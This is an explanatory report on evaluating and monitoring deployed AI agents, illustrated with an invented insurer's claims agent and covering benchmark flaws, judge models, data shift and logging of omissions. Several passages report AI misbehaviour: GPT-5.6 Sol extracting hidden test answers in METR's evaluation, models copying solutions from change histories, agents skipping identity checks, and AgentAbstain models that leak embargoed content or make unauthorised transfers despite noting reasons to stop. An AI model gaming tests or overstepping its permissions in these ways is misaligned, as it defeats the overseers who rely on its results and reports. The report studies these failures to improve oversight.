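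OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed these and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The engineers looked only at flagged tasks, so there may be more broken tasks among the other 445.

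The best pass rate had by then reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a third of the broken ones must have counted as passes. Some may be easy to pass because their tests check too little. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. This range is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

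### How accurate are judge models?

Judge models are easier to set up than tests, but their accuracy varies. Wang and colleagues combined six methods of judging phone-agent runs with five models and compared the verdicts with the labels the students finally agreed on. The 30 combinations were between 76% and 91% accurate. The best therefore agreed with the final labels about as closely as two students agreed with each other, although the comparison is loose because the students settled their disagreements by discussion. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

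A simple method, which gives the model the instruction, the actions and 48 screenshots from across the run, worked best or nearly best with every model. Methods that relied on the last screenshot could miss a task that the agent had completed earlier in the run.

Different judge models also made opposite kinds of errors. Among the runs that Wang and colleagues found at least four of five methods got wrong, GPT-5-mini had mostly rejected successful runs (30 of 48 cases), while Qwen2.5-VL had nearly always accepted failed ones (71 of 78). On one set of tasks, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both 88.8% accurate, but when they passed a run, GPT-5.2 was right 93.7% of the time and Qwen 80.2%. An insurer that wants to avoid wrong payments would choose a different judge from one that wants to avoid needless reviews, and neither could make that choice from accuracy alone.

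*iOSWorld* (2026), another benchmark of phone agents, compared two automated judges with people on 128 runs. One judge passed 188 criteria that people had failed, and the other passed 79 such criteria.

Good agreement between a judge model and people can also be misleading. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled 100 runs using exactly the information the judge model had. This makes the comparison fair, but the experts and the model will both miss anything that information leaves out. For example, a claims handler and a judge model given only the form and the plumber's invoice may agree that the agent was right to decline the floor claim, even though neither document shows how long the joint had been leaking.

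Sometimes the judge model reports a problem and the software around it does nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand, using software-generated conversations. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the gate passed all 125 conversations in which the judge model had noted a suspected bug. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke one of a few fixed rules, and it never used the judge's scores.

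The rubric made things worse because it had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge model therefore filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts under brand voice. The study covers one agent at one company, so its numbers may not apply elsewhere. But the correction formula fails for any gate that, like this one, passes everything. Such a gate has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

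### Right results by wrong routes

A correct result doesn't show that the agent reached it properly. The agent might pay the burst-pipe claim without looking up the policy. If the policy happens to be in force, the final database would look as it should, but the same shortcut would lead to a wrong payment on a lapsed policy.

METR (2026) encountered this problem on a large scale when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR tested the model on more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it submitted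 intermediate solutions designed to reveal the hidden tests.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts those runs:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | No interval reported |

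METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a run with cheating as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that's true. Leaving such runs out removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes measures how good the model is at getting a pass by any method. Even the lowest figure counts any cheating that METR failed to detect as success.

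Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had cheated by copying solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The copied code was correct, so it passed the tests.

An agent can also pass a check by luck. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry it out. Some of these runs still counted as successes.

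### Scoring the procedure as well

Some researchers now score the procedure as well as the result. Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench's airline and online-shopping tasks. They counted a success as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described the policy and the data accurately, had done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They used GPT-5 as the judge.

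| Model | Shopping: all successes | Shopping: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. Mistral's model did better than Kimi's on shopping tasks when only results counted, but worse when violations counted too. Counting violations lowered consistency even more, and GPT-5 succeeded without a violation in all four attempts on only 24% of shopping tasks.

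The researchers checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95% of the flags. This suggests that false accusations were rare, but it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. That matters because GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as other models', and any leniency towards its own would have appeared as missed violations. The method also treats every violation as equally serious.

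Sharma and colleagues' results show why the severity of a violation matters. Their program, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and look for violations in the agent's traces. Of 58 runs by the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect τ²-bench result, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. By far the most frequent violation was a minor one, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In 11 instances the model added up amounts itself instead of using the required calculator. Another model, o4-mini, skipped a required identity check seven times, which could expose a customer's account to a stranger.

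AgentPex costs about two cents per trace, so checking the insurer's 1,000 claims a month would cost around $20. But it can't replace checking the outcome. Sharma and colleagues used its score for how well the agent followed output rules to predict which runs had failed, and a typical threshold caught only 48% of the failures. They note that errors in the final database often can't be detected reliably from the conversation.

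*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) extends this kind of scoring to agents that operate a desktop computer. A judge model labels each step with the part of the task it addresses and whether it makes progress. A single run can include hundreds of screenshots, which add up to about 500 megabytes in one request, and the researchers got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

### Letting results choose which traces to read

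Results don't depend on the agent's account of what it did, which is the best argument for judging by them. An agent that can edit its own log usually can't edit the bank's records, and comparing payments with approved claims takes very little work. But results are no longer independent if the agent can reach the checker, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it found the hidden tests. The insurer should therefore keep its checks, and the answers they use, where the agent can't access them.

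Checking results has other limits that better checkers won't remove. Many results arrive too late to stop a payment, and some never arrive, for example when the agent turns a policyholder away before she has made a claim. If the agent opened forty other customers' files while handling the burst-pipe claim, the final database would look the same as if it hadn't. A wrong result also gives little indication of which step to fix.

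It therefore seems best to run a quick check on every outcome and use the results to decide which traces to read closely. In the earlier example, the checker failed 224 claims. Reading the traces for those claims would uncover 210 of the 300 wrong decisions, while the other 14 traces would be for decisions that were right.

The other 90 wrong decisions are among the 776 passes, so the insurer should also investigate a random sample of those. Fifty would contain about six wrong decisions on average. Checking them would correct only a few claims, but it would help the insurer estimate how often passes are wrong and whether that rate is changing. If the insurer found no wrong decisions among the fifty, up to about 6% of all passes could still be wrong. OpenAI's engineers reviewed no unflagged SWE-bench Pro tasks, so their audit couldn't provide a comparable estimate.

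An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way, and checking the result won't reveal this, so a separate check is needed. A program like AgentPex could scan every trace for violations of a few serious rules, such as paying a claim without looking up the policy. If the insurer had the program check every rule in the agent's instructions, it might flag most of the traces, and the claims handlers would soon stop reading the alerts.

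The insurer can also use complaints and overturned refusals to choose which traces to review, but these often come months after the run. It must therefore keep traces for that long, including those of claims that passed every earlier check.

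## How can behaviour be followed when the data change?

Measurements of an agent apply to the kind of claims it was handling at the time. If the insurer tested its agent on typed forms, the results may not hold once people send photographs. In the earlier example, the agent declined 8% of claims when they arrived as forms and 15% in the first month of photographs. The switch to photographs is the obvious explanation, but other things may have changed in the same month.

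### Four changes behind the same rise

A manager who watches only the monthly refusal rate can't distinguish between these:

| What changed | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Policyholders send photographs instead of typing | Refusal rate for each data type |
| File layout or tool interface | The policy database starts listing the policyholder's share in pence, so £250 becomes 25000 | Tool results before and after the change |
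| Mix of cases | A storm brings many roof claims, which the policy often excludes | Refusal rate for each kind of damage |
| Model version | The provider updates the model | Old claims, run again |

The change to pence would be easy to miss because the lookup would still succeed and return a number. The agent would then decline a £2,400 claim because the claim would seem smaller than the policyholder's share. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a study in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from tools far less often than explicit errors.

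A change in the mix of cases can produce the whole rise. Suppose the agent declines 5% of pipe claims and 25% of storm claims. If 15% of claims are storm claims and the rest are pipe claims, it declines 8% overall. In a month when half are storm claims, it declines 15%, though it treats each kind of claim as before.

Ordinary software monitoring, which counts errors and delays, would miss all of this. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes silent model updates and input changes as the same kind of failure, and estimates that teams take between a day and several weeks to notice them.

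### Shifts in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Statisticians classify changes in the data by what stays constant. Let *x* be the contents of a claim and *y* the correct decision on it.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the correct decision for any given claim, P(*y* | *x*), doesn't. The insurer might start selling policies for older houses and receive more claims about lead pipes.

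In a label shift, the frequency of each correct decision, P(*y*), changes, but claims with the same correct decision look the same as before, so P(*x* | *y*) is constant. For instance, fraudsters might submit more fake claims of the usual kind.

In a concept shift, the relation P(*y* | *x*) changes. If the insurer shortens its limit for covered leaks from 14 days to 7, it should now decline a ten-day leak that it used to pay for. The incoming claims may look the same as before, so nobody will find this shift by monitoring inputs. Someone has to compare the agent's decisions with what is correct now.

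A new model version changes how the agent responds to a claim, P(*a* | *x*), where *a* is the agent's decision, but it changes none of these. Real changes rarely fit only one definition. Accepting photographs alters the inputs, but it may also attract people who would never have filled in a form, and their claims may deserve refusal more or less often.

### What must the insurer keep from a photograph or a call?

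Suppose the policyholder with the warped kitchen floor phones on Monday 1 June 2026 and says the joint gave way "on the thirtieth, while I was away for the weekend". The speech recogniser writes "on the thirteenth". The insurer covers leaks of up to 14 days, and the agent declines the claim because 19 days have passed since the transcribed date.

An investigator who has only the transcript will notice that 13 May was a Wednesday, and may conclude that the agent ignored an obvious contradiction and chose the date that let it decline. She might then recommend instructions about checking dates, or a better model. If she can play the recording, she'll hear "thirtieth" and know that the mistake happened before the agent received anything.

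To make this possible, the insurer needs to keep three things:

- the original recording or photograph, or at least its hash
- the text that the software extracted from it
- the name, version and settings of that software

A hash alone is a weak substitute for the original. If the policyholder produces her own copy of a photograph, the insurer can use the hash to confirm it's the same file, but nobody can recover a deleted recording from its hash. The software version lets the insurer find and rerun every other call that the same recogniser transcribed. If the software shrinks photographs before the model receives them, the insurer should also keep the smaller version or be able to recreate it.

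Converting an agent's input from speech to text can greatly affect how well it performs. *Talk2Agent* (2026) tested one agent on the same 60 tasks, three times with each kind of input. The agent completed about 41% of them from the original text and 24% from transcripts by a speech recogniser called Parakeet. With transcripts by a Gemini model, it completed between 37% and 43%, depending on the further processing the researchers added. Someone who had only the Parakeet transcripts and the results might conclude that the agent was much less capable than it was.

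Current logging conventions cover part of what is needed. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows three ways to record an image or audio file: storing the data itself, linking to it, or giving the identifier of a file uploaded earlier. Optional fields describe the data type and file format. A link is poor evidence if someone can replace the file it leads to. The record types in OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util* have no field for a hash, for a link between a recording and its transcript, or for the version of the converter, so the insurer has to add its own.

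Privacy and storage settings can remove the image from the trace altogether. *Multimodal attributes*, part of another set of conventions called OpenInference, describes one setting that hides input images and another that limits the size of those stored. The limit in its example is 10 kilobytes, and a phone photograph is often hundreds of times larger.

### Measuring a change in the mix

If the insurer records the data type of each claim, it can measure how much the mix has changed. The usual measure in credit scoring is the population stability index. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) defines it as the sum, over all groups, of

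(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose the shares of forms, photographs and calls move from 70/20/10 to 50/20/30:

| Data type | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
| Photographs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.099 | 0.220 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.29 |

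Under a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. These thresholds are the same for any sample size, although the index expected by chance depends on both the sample size and the number of groups. With ten groups and 100 claims in each period, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.18 on average.

The index also fails in the first month of photographs, when the insurer most wants it, because their old share is zero and the formula divides by it. An analyst could replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If photographs go from nothing to 10% of claims, a placeholder of 1% gives an index of 0.22, 0.1% gives 0.47, and 0.01% gives 0.70.

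Even when the index works, it measures the mix of claims, not the agent's performance. The agent can perform disastrously in a month when the index is zero, for example if the share of photographs stays constant but they now show flooded cellars instead of small stains.

### When can old results be reweighted?

If the insurer has earlier results for every data type, it can estimate the effect of a new mix without checking any new claims. Suppose the agent was right on 95% of forms, 90% of photographs and 80% of calls. When the mix was 70% forms, 20% photographs and 10% calls, it was right on 92.5% of claims overall. If the mix changes to 50/20/30 and accuracy on each type stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 89.5%. The new mix alone is therefore enough to explain a measured fall of about three points.

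This calculation gives each old claim a weight equal to the new share of its type divided by the old share. It assumes that the agent performs as well on new claims of each type as it did on old ones, and it needs old claims of every type. If photographs are new and now make up 30% of claims, the insurer has no old photographs to reweight. If the agent is right on 95% of the forms that make up the rest, the insurer can conclude only that its overall accuracy is between 66.5% and 96.5%.

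A few old cases are too few for a reliable estimate. If the insurer had received only five photographs during a trial, its estimate of the agent's accuracy on 30% of the new claims would depend on those five, and one wrong decision would lower the overall estimate by six percentage points. Even within one data type, new cases can be unlike the old ones, as with the small stains and the flooded cellars. The insurer has to run the agent on any cases unlike those in the old results, or have people check them.

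### Rerunning a fixed set of claims

The insurer can check whether the agent itself has changed by keeping a set of old claims and rerunning them after every update and at regular intervals. The inputs, including the stored tool results, are the same each time, so a difference in the decisions can't come from a new mix of cases or a changed database.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions, where an outcome is a category such as "answer" or "escalate". This can reveal changes that cancel out in the totals. If seven claims out of 200 switch from "pay" to "decline" and another seven switch the other way, the refusal rate stays the same, but 7% of claims have a different outcome. As *RADE* points out, some changes may be improvements, and the measure misses changes within a category. For example, payments of £2,150 and £1,250 both count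 as "pay".

Model outputs vary even without an update, so the insurer also needs to know how often one version gives different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known comparison of GPT versions from March and June 2023, which found large changes on several tasks. When the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If the insurer's agent varied as much as in the second case, a 7% change after an update might be only ordinary variation.

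A provider can change a model without announcing it. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the one that responded, such as `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. These fields help when the provider changes the name. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

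*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked for such changes much more often. The researchers sent short requests every hour to 189 model services from ten providers for over four months and recorded the next-token probabilities. They concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread, even for models whose weights are public. At one provider, Fireworks, they detected nine changes across 14 services, or about 2.2 per service per year. The test costs about $0.14 a year for each service, compared with $332 for an alternative that uses exam questions. It is good at detecting changes, but a small shift in token probabilities may not alter any claim decision, so the insurer would still have to rerun its fixed set.

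*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests blocking an update automatically if it fails such tests. This works when the customer chooses when to adopt a new version. If the provider has already replaced the model behind the same name, the customer can stop using the new model but can't go back to the old one.

A fixed set also becomes outdated as the data change. A set of last winter's forms can reveal a change in the model, but not how the agent handles photographs. *RADE* therefore recommends adding a new set drawn from current conditions.

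### The same claim as a form, a photograph and a call

Photo claims may differ from form claims in content as well as format. To separate the two effects, the insurer can test the same claims in each format. It might take 100 old claims, photograph the printed forms, and have someone read each one over the phone. It would then run every version several times and look for claims where the decision depends on the format.

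van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, ran a test of this kind on 15 models. They presented questions as text, as an image of the same text, and as a mixture of the two. The images had black letters on a white background, and the researchers counted only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly. The share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all three times ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. The best model, GPT-5-mini, still failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it could solve in another.

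Misread text doesn't explain these failures, so a model can transcribe an image perfectly and still make a different decision than it would have made from a typed form. Asking the models to transcribe the image before answering helped some and hurt others. In a harder version of the test, colour and resolution also affected the results. The models are small or fairly old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a photograph of a crumpled invoice is much harder to read than a clean image.

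The results for speech vary more, partly because some comparisons also change the model. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench for voice agents. GPT-5 completed 85% of them by text, while three voice agents completed 31 to 51% with clear speech and 26 to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. But the voice agents are different models that have to reply quickly, while GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason this way, completed 54%, slightly more than the best voice agent with clear speech.

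Studies that give the same model both audio and text find smaller gaps than *τ-Voice* does. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar (2026) turned existing tests of tool calls into audio, and on one of them models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower than with text. In *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, six Gemini configurations did equally well with audio and text, while nine configurations of open-weight models did about 6 to 8 points worse with audio. Much of the gap in *τ-Voice* therefore probably comes from the choice of models.

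Averages can also hide which callers are most affected by errors. On the shopping tasks in *τ-Voice*, varied accents lowered the success rate of xAI's agent from 48% to 30%, but Google's by only about one point. The accents were synthetic, so Ray and colleagues call these results indicative. They also examined 91 failed conversations and found that agents often couldn't complete the identity check because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out. An insurer should therefore compare results by accent as well as by data type, if the law allows.

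### What happens when tools or layouts change?

The insurer can similarly test a new tool interface by keeping the claim the same and changing only the interface. *WebPageBench* (2026) does this for agents that use websites. It keeps the instruction and the test for success the same, but one version of a page has a pop-up calendar and the other has a plain date field. A difference in the success rate then reflects the type of date input, provided there are enough runs to rule out chance.

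The tools that agents use change often. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the version histories of 515 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The researchers also tested a separate group of online servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

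They then had a language model alter the tools on 123 servers while preserving the original functions, and ran 12 models on 201 tasks before and after. A judge model scored how well each agent had fulfilled its task, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 |
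| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 lost about 14%, although they had started slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. In the three strongest models, planning and reasoning errors rose by about a third, while badly formed tool calls didn't increase significantly. In one task, an agent had to list trains from Beijing to Shanghai. After someone reworded a tool's description, the agent looked up station codes first and then searched only one pair of stations. Every call worked, but the list was incomplete.

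The paper's check against real changes is harder to interpret. On 50 real older versions of the servers, the three models scored 4 to 12% lower than on the current ones. Liu and colleagues take this to confirm that real changes cause the same problem. But the agents did worse with the older tools, so the tools had not simply become harder to use over time. The tasks may just have suited the versions they were written for. The result is still a warning for a company whose instructions refer to last year's tools.

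Screen layouts also affect how well agents perform. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), disturbances in the interface reduced the success of desktop and web agents by 13.8 to 42.9% relative to their undisturbed results. Agents with identical scores on undisturbed screens could differ sharply on disturbed ones. *OpenApps* (2025) ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on fifteen simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, and found that success could vary considerably with the apps' content and appearance.

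Researchers created most of these changes themselves, but *SKILL.nb* (2026) gives a real example from GitLab, a website for managing code. In version 15.7, users open the history of changes by clicking the number of changes, while versions 16.11 and 18.9 each have a History button, but in different places. An agent that has memorised where to click could fail even though its task is the same. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) describes as untested this situation in which an agent's memory still reflects the old tools.

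### Crossing old and new models with old and new data

Sometimes two changes arrive together. Suppose the provider updates the model in the same week that the insurer starts accepting photographs. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns about a similar case, in which a company changes the model and its instructions at once, and recommends testing each change separately before testing both. The insurer can run both models on both sets of claims:

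| Refusal rate | Last winter's form claims | This month's photo claims |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 13% |
| New model | 9% | 15% |

The dashboard would show only the rise in refusals from 8% to 15%. The new claims raise the refusal rate by 5 points with the old model and 6 with the new one. The new model raises it by 1 point on forms and 2 on photographs. Most of the rise comes from the new claims, though the update may have slightly increased refusals of photo claims in particular. With 300 claims in each cell, however, a one-point difference is only three claims and could easily be due to chance.

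This requires the old model, so the insurer should run a sample of photo claims through it before the provider withdraws it, and keep the results. After a silent update, the old model is no longer available, but the insurer can still make half the comparison using the stored decisions on the fixed set.

The table also doesn't show whether the extra refusals are wrong. To find out whether the agent is misreading the photographs, the insurer could ask claims handlers to type up 100 of the photo claims as forms and run those as well. If the agent still declines about 15%, the photographs probably aren't causing the extra refusals. Someone still has to decide which claims should have been declined.

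### Checking a small sample by hand

Suppose a larger insurer has a judge model assess the agent's decisions on 5,000 photo claims, and the judge model passes 90% of them. Claims handlers then use the original photographs to check the agent's decisions on a random 200 of these claims. The judge model passes 91% of those 200 decisions, and the handlers pass 83%.

Prediction-powered inference combines these figures. Fiedler cites the method from a 2023 article in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues. It starts with the judge model's result on all the claims and corrects it by the average difference between the handlers and the judge model on the checked ones:

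90% + (83% − 91%) = 82%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how much the differences vary from claim to claim. Each difference is −1 if only the judge model passes the claim, +1 if only the handlers do, and 0 if they agree. With 21 claims of the first kind and 5 of the other, the average is −0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.35² / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 5,000) ≈ 0.049,

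or about 5 percentage points. The true pass rate is therefore probably between 77% and 87%, and the judge model's 90% is too high.

The 5,000 automatic judgements add little. The handlers' 200 labels alone would give 83%, plus or minus 5.2 points. If the handlers and the judge model had disagreed on only four claims, the margin would have been about 2 points. To reach a 2-point margin with the judge model as it is, the handlers would have to check about 1,400 claims.

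Unlike the correction formula for a checker, this method doesn't require the insurer to assume that the judge model's old error rates still apply to photographs, because the handlers' labels come from the photo claims. But the sample has to be random. If the handlers check only disputed claims, the average difference may not hold for other claims. A sample of 200 claims is enough for one overall figure, but not for a separate figure on, for example, photographs taken in poor light if the sample contains only ten of them.

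### How much is known about working agents?

Most of the evidence above comes from benchmarks. The hourly monitoring of model services covers real products, but it measures the probabilities of single tokens rather than how agents complete tasks. None of these studies followed a working agent while a company introduced a new data type, with people checking the agent's decisions before and after the change.

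Surveys suggest that many companies couldn't supply such data. In *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% of 27 companies with AI products had low confidence in whether model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. The sample is small, and the researchers were promoting a benchmark to address the problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is larger, with 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites it as finding that 74% of production agents depended mainly on human evaluation, and that 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The people overseeing these agents may well notice when photographs cause trouble, but a researcher can't measure the change unless those people record their corrections.

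*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviewed academic and commercial sources and found that most of those on generative AI made claims about production use without evaluating them. One vendor of monitoring tools reported that over 4,000 teams used its product, and another that it had monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. Neither number measures how many real changes the tools caught or missed.

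## How can anyone check what an agent decided not to do?

A rise in refusals is visible because the agent calls a "decline" tool each time. An action that the agent should have taken and didn't is harder to find. Suppose the invented insurer requires its agent to refer a claim to an experienced human handler if the same house has had two or more claims in the past three years, because a third burst pipe may mean bad plumbing or fraud. The log for one such house contains a policy lookup but no referral.

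### Six explanations for a missing referral

| What happened | Did the agent decide not to refer the claim? | Where someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused to refer it | Yes | Its message or written reasoning |
| The agent asked the policyholder a question first | It decided to wait | The outgoing message |
| The agent stopped without explanation | Unclear | A start marker with no end marker |
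| The gateway blocked the referral | No, it tried to refer | The gateway's log of rejected calls |
| The agent never considered a referral | No | A list of claims that met the rule |
| The agent referred it, but the recorder missed this | No | The claims handlers' inbox |

It can be sensible for an agent to ask the policyholder a question, but if the policyholder never answers, the claim may go unreferred even though no one decided against referring it. An agent that stops silently may have judged that it shouldn't continue, or the harness may have ended the run because it reached the length limit.

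A blocked action is easy to mistake for a decision not to act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three models requested a $5,000,000 bank transfer that they should have withheld. The transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. Anyone checking the balance afterwards would have found it unchanged, as if the models had refused.

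The insurer needs to know which explanation is right because each requires a different fix. If the agent misread the rule, someone should reword it, but rewording wouldn't help if the gateway rejected the call because a permission had expired.

### Markers, sequence numbers and rejected calls

Nian and colleagues suggest that a log may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run, to distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but went unrecorded.

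For the referral rule, the harness could write "referral check started" and later "referral check finished, no referral". If both entries are there, the check ran and ended without a referral. If only the first is there, something interrupted the check. If neither is there, either the check never began or the recorder wasn't working. To tell these two cases apart, the recorder could write a short entry every minute, even when the agent is idle. If those entries were missing for part of Tuesday afternoon, a lack of recorded referrals during the gap wouldn't show that the agent made none.

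Sequence numbers can reveal a lost entry. If a log contains entries 1, 2, 3 and 5, someone should look for entry 4. This works only if the software assigns each number before the entry can get lost. A recorder that numbers entries as it writes them will produce an unbroken sequence even if a step never reached it. The harness could instead number each tool call before sending it, and the gateway could log the same number. Losing the last entries leaves no gap, so the end marker should include the total number of steps.

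The gateway also needs to record the calls it rejects in as much detail as those it accepts, including the rule that blocked each one. Otherwise the insurer may think the agent chose not to act when in fact the gateway stopped it.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording an agent's pauses as events. Before an agent acts, software checks whether the conditions for that action hold. If they don't, the software blocks the call and has the agent ask for the missing information, make one limited check, or hand the matter to a person. It also records which condition failed, what happened next and how it ended. An investigator can then read about the pause instead of inferring it from a gap in the record.

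None of this helps if the agent pays the claim without starting the referral check. The insurer could solve that by having the harness start the check for every claim and require the agent to answer "refer" or "don't refer", with a reason. Every claim would then have an entry, though the reason given might not be useful.

### Is a written rejection evidence of real deliberation?

If the log contains the sentence "I considered referring this claim, but the earlier claims were minor," it shows that the model produced text about a referral, but not that the model considered making one or that the size of the earlier claims affected the result.

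A model that has to fill in a field called "alternatives considered" will almost always write something there. It may do so after it has already chosen an action, and it can produce a plausible rejected plan as easily as a plausible explanation of a plan it followed. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision, and for a rejected plan there is no action to compare the reasoning with.

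In several cases from AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a model identified a reason to stop but continued anyway. GPT-5.4 quoted a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Outputs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 mentioned that a required verification tool was missing, but both models then made unauthorised transfers of $500. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that reason in a tool result.

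A rejected plan is better evidence if it leads to a testable prediction. If the agent didn't refer the claim because the earlier claims were small, it should refer it when they are large. An investigator can change the earlier claims from £200 to £20,000 in a copy of the system and rerun the decision twenty times. If the agent still almost never refers the claim, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. If referrals become common, the size of the earlier claims does affect the decision, though the agent may have written its reason without comparing alternatives.

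### Counting omissions against a separate list

Over ten months, the insurer's agent handles 10,000 claims and refers 340 of them. A manager reads all 340 referrals and finds them all correct. She could reasonably conclude that the agent applies the rule well.

But the claims database contains 400 claims that met the rule. The agent missed 60 of them, so its omission rate is 60 / 400, or 15%. Even a perfect review of the referrals couldn't have revealed this, because they don't include the 60 missed claims. Dividing by all 10,000 claims would give 0.6%, but that figure is low mostly because few houses have had so many claims.

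The list of 400 must come from a source other than the agent's log. Suppose the agent looked up the claims history for only 350 of those houses and referred 340. An analyst who used the agent's lookups to find claims that met the rule would report 10 omissions out of 350, or about 3%. The analyst would miss the other 50 omissions because the agent never looked up the claims history for those houses.

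Independence can fail in less obvious ways. If the agent types the addresses into the claims database, a misspelt street name could hide a house's earlier claims from both the agent and the analyst. Addresses from the policy records would be safer. For a rule about returning phone calls, the list of calls could come from the phone system, and for a rule about telling people when a payment fails, the list of failed payments could come from the bank.

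The rule also needs a deadline. If the agent has two days to refer a claim, failing to refer one that arrived this morning isn't an omission yet. Someone should also look for the 60 missing referrals in the claims handlers' inbox before counting them as omissions. If ten of them are there, the omission rate is 50 / 400, or 12.5%, and the insurer also has a problem with how it records referrals.

Some rules depend on judgement, such as "refer any claim with signs of structural damage". No database field identifies those claims, so people have to read some. If there are 60 omissions among 9,660 unreferred claims, a random sample of 500 would contain only about three of them. A more efficient method would be to search for words such as "crack" and "sagging", check most of the claims that contain them, and check a smaller random share of the rest. The analyst has to give each claim from the lightly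 checked group more weight, or the estimated number of omissions will be too high.

### What would have happened to the declined claims?

With a referral rule, someone can at least establish which claims met it. Refusals present another difficulty, because the insurer often learns nothing more about a claim after declining it. The policyholder may pay for the repair herself or leave the floor warped. If the insurer pays the claim, it may later receive a repair invoice or evidence of fraud.

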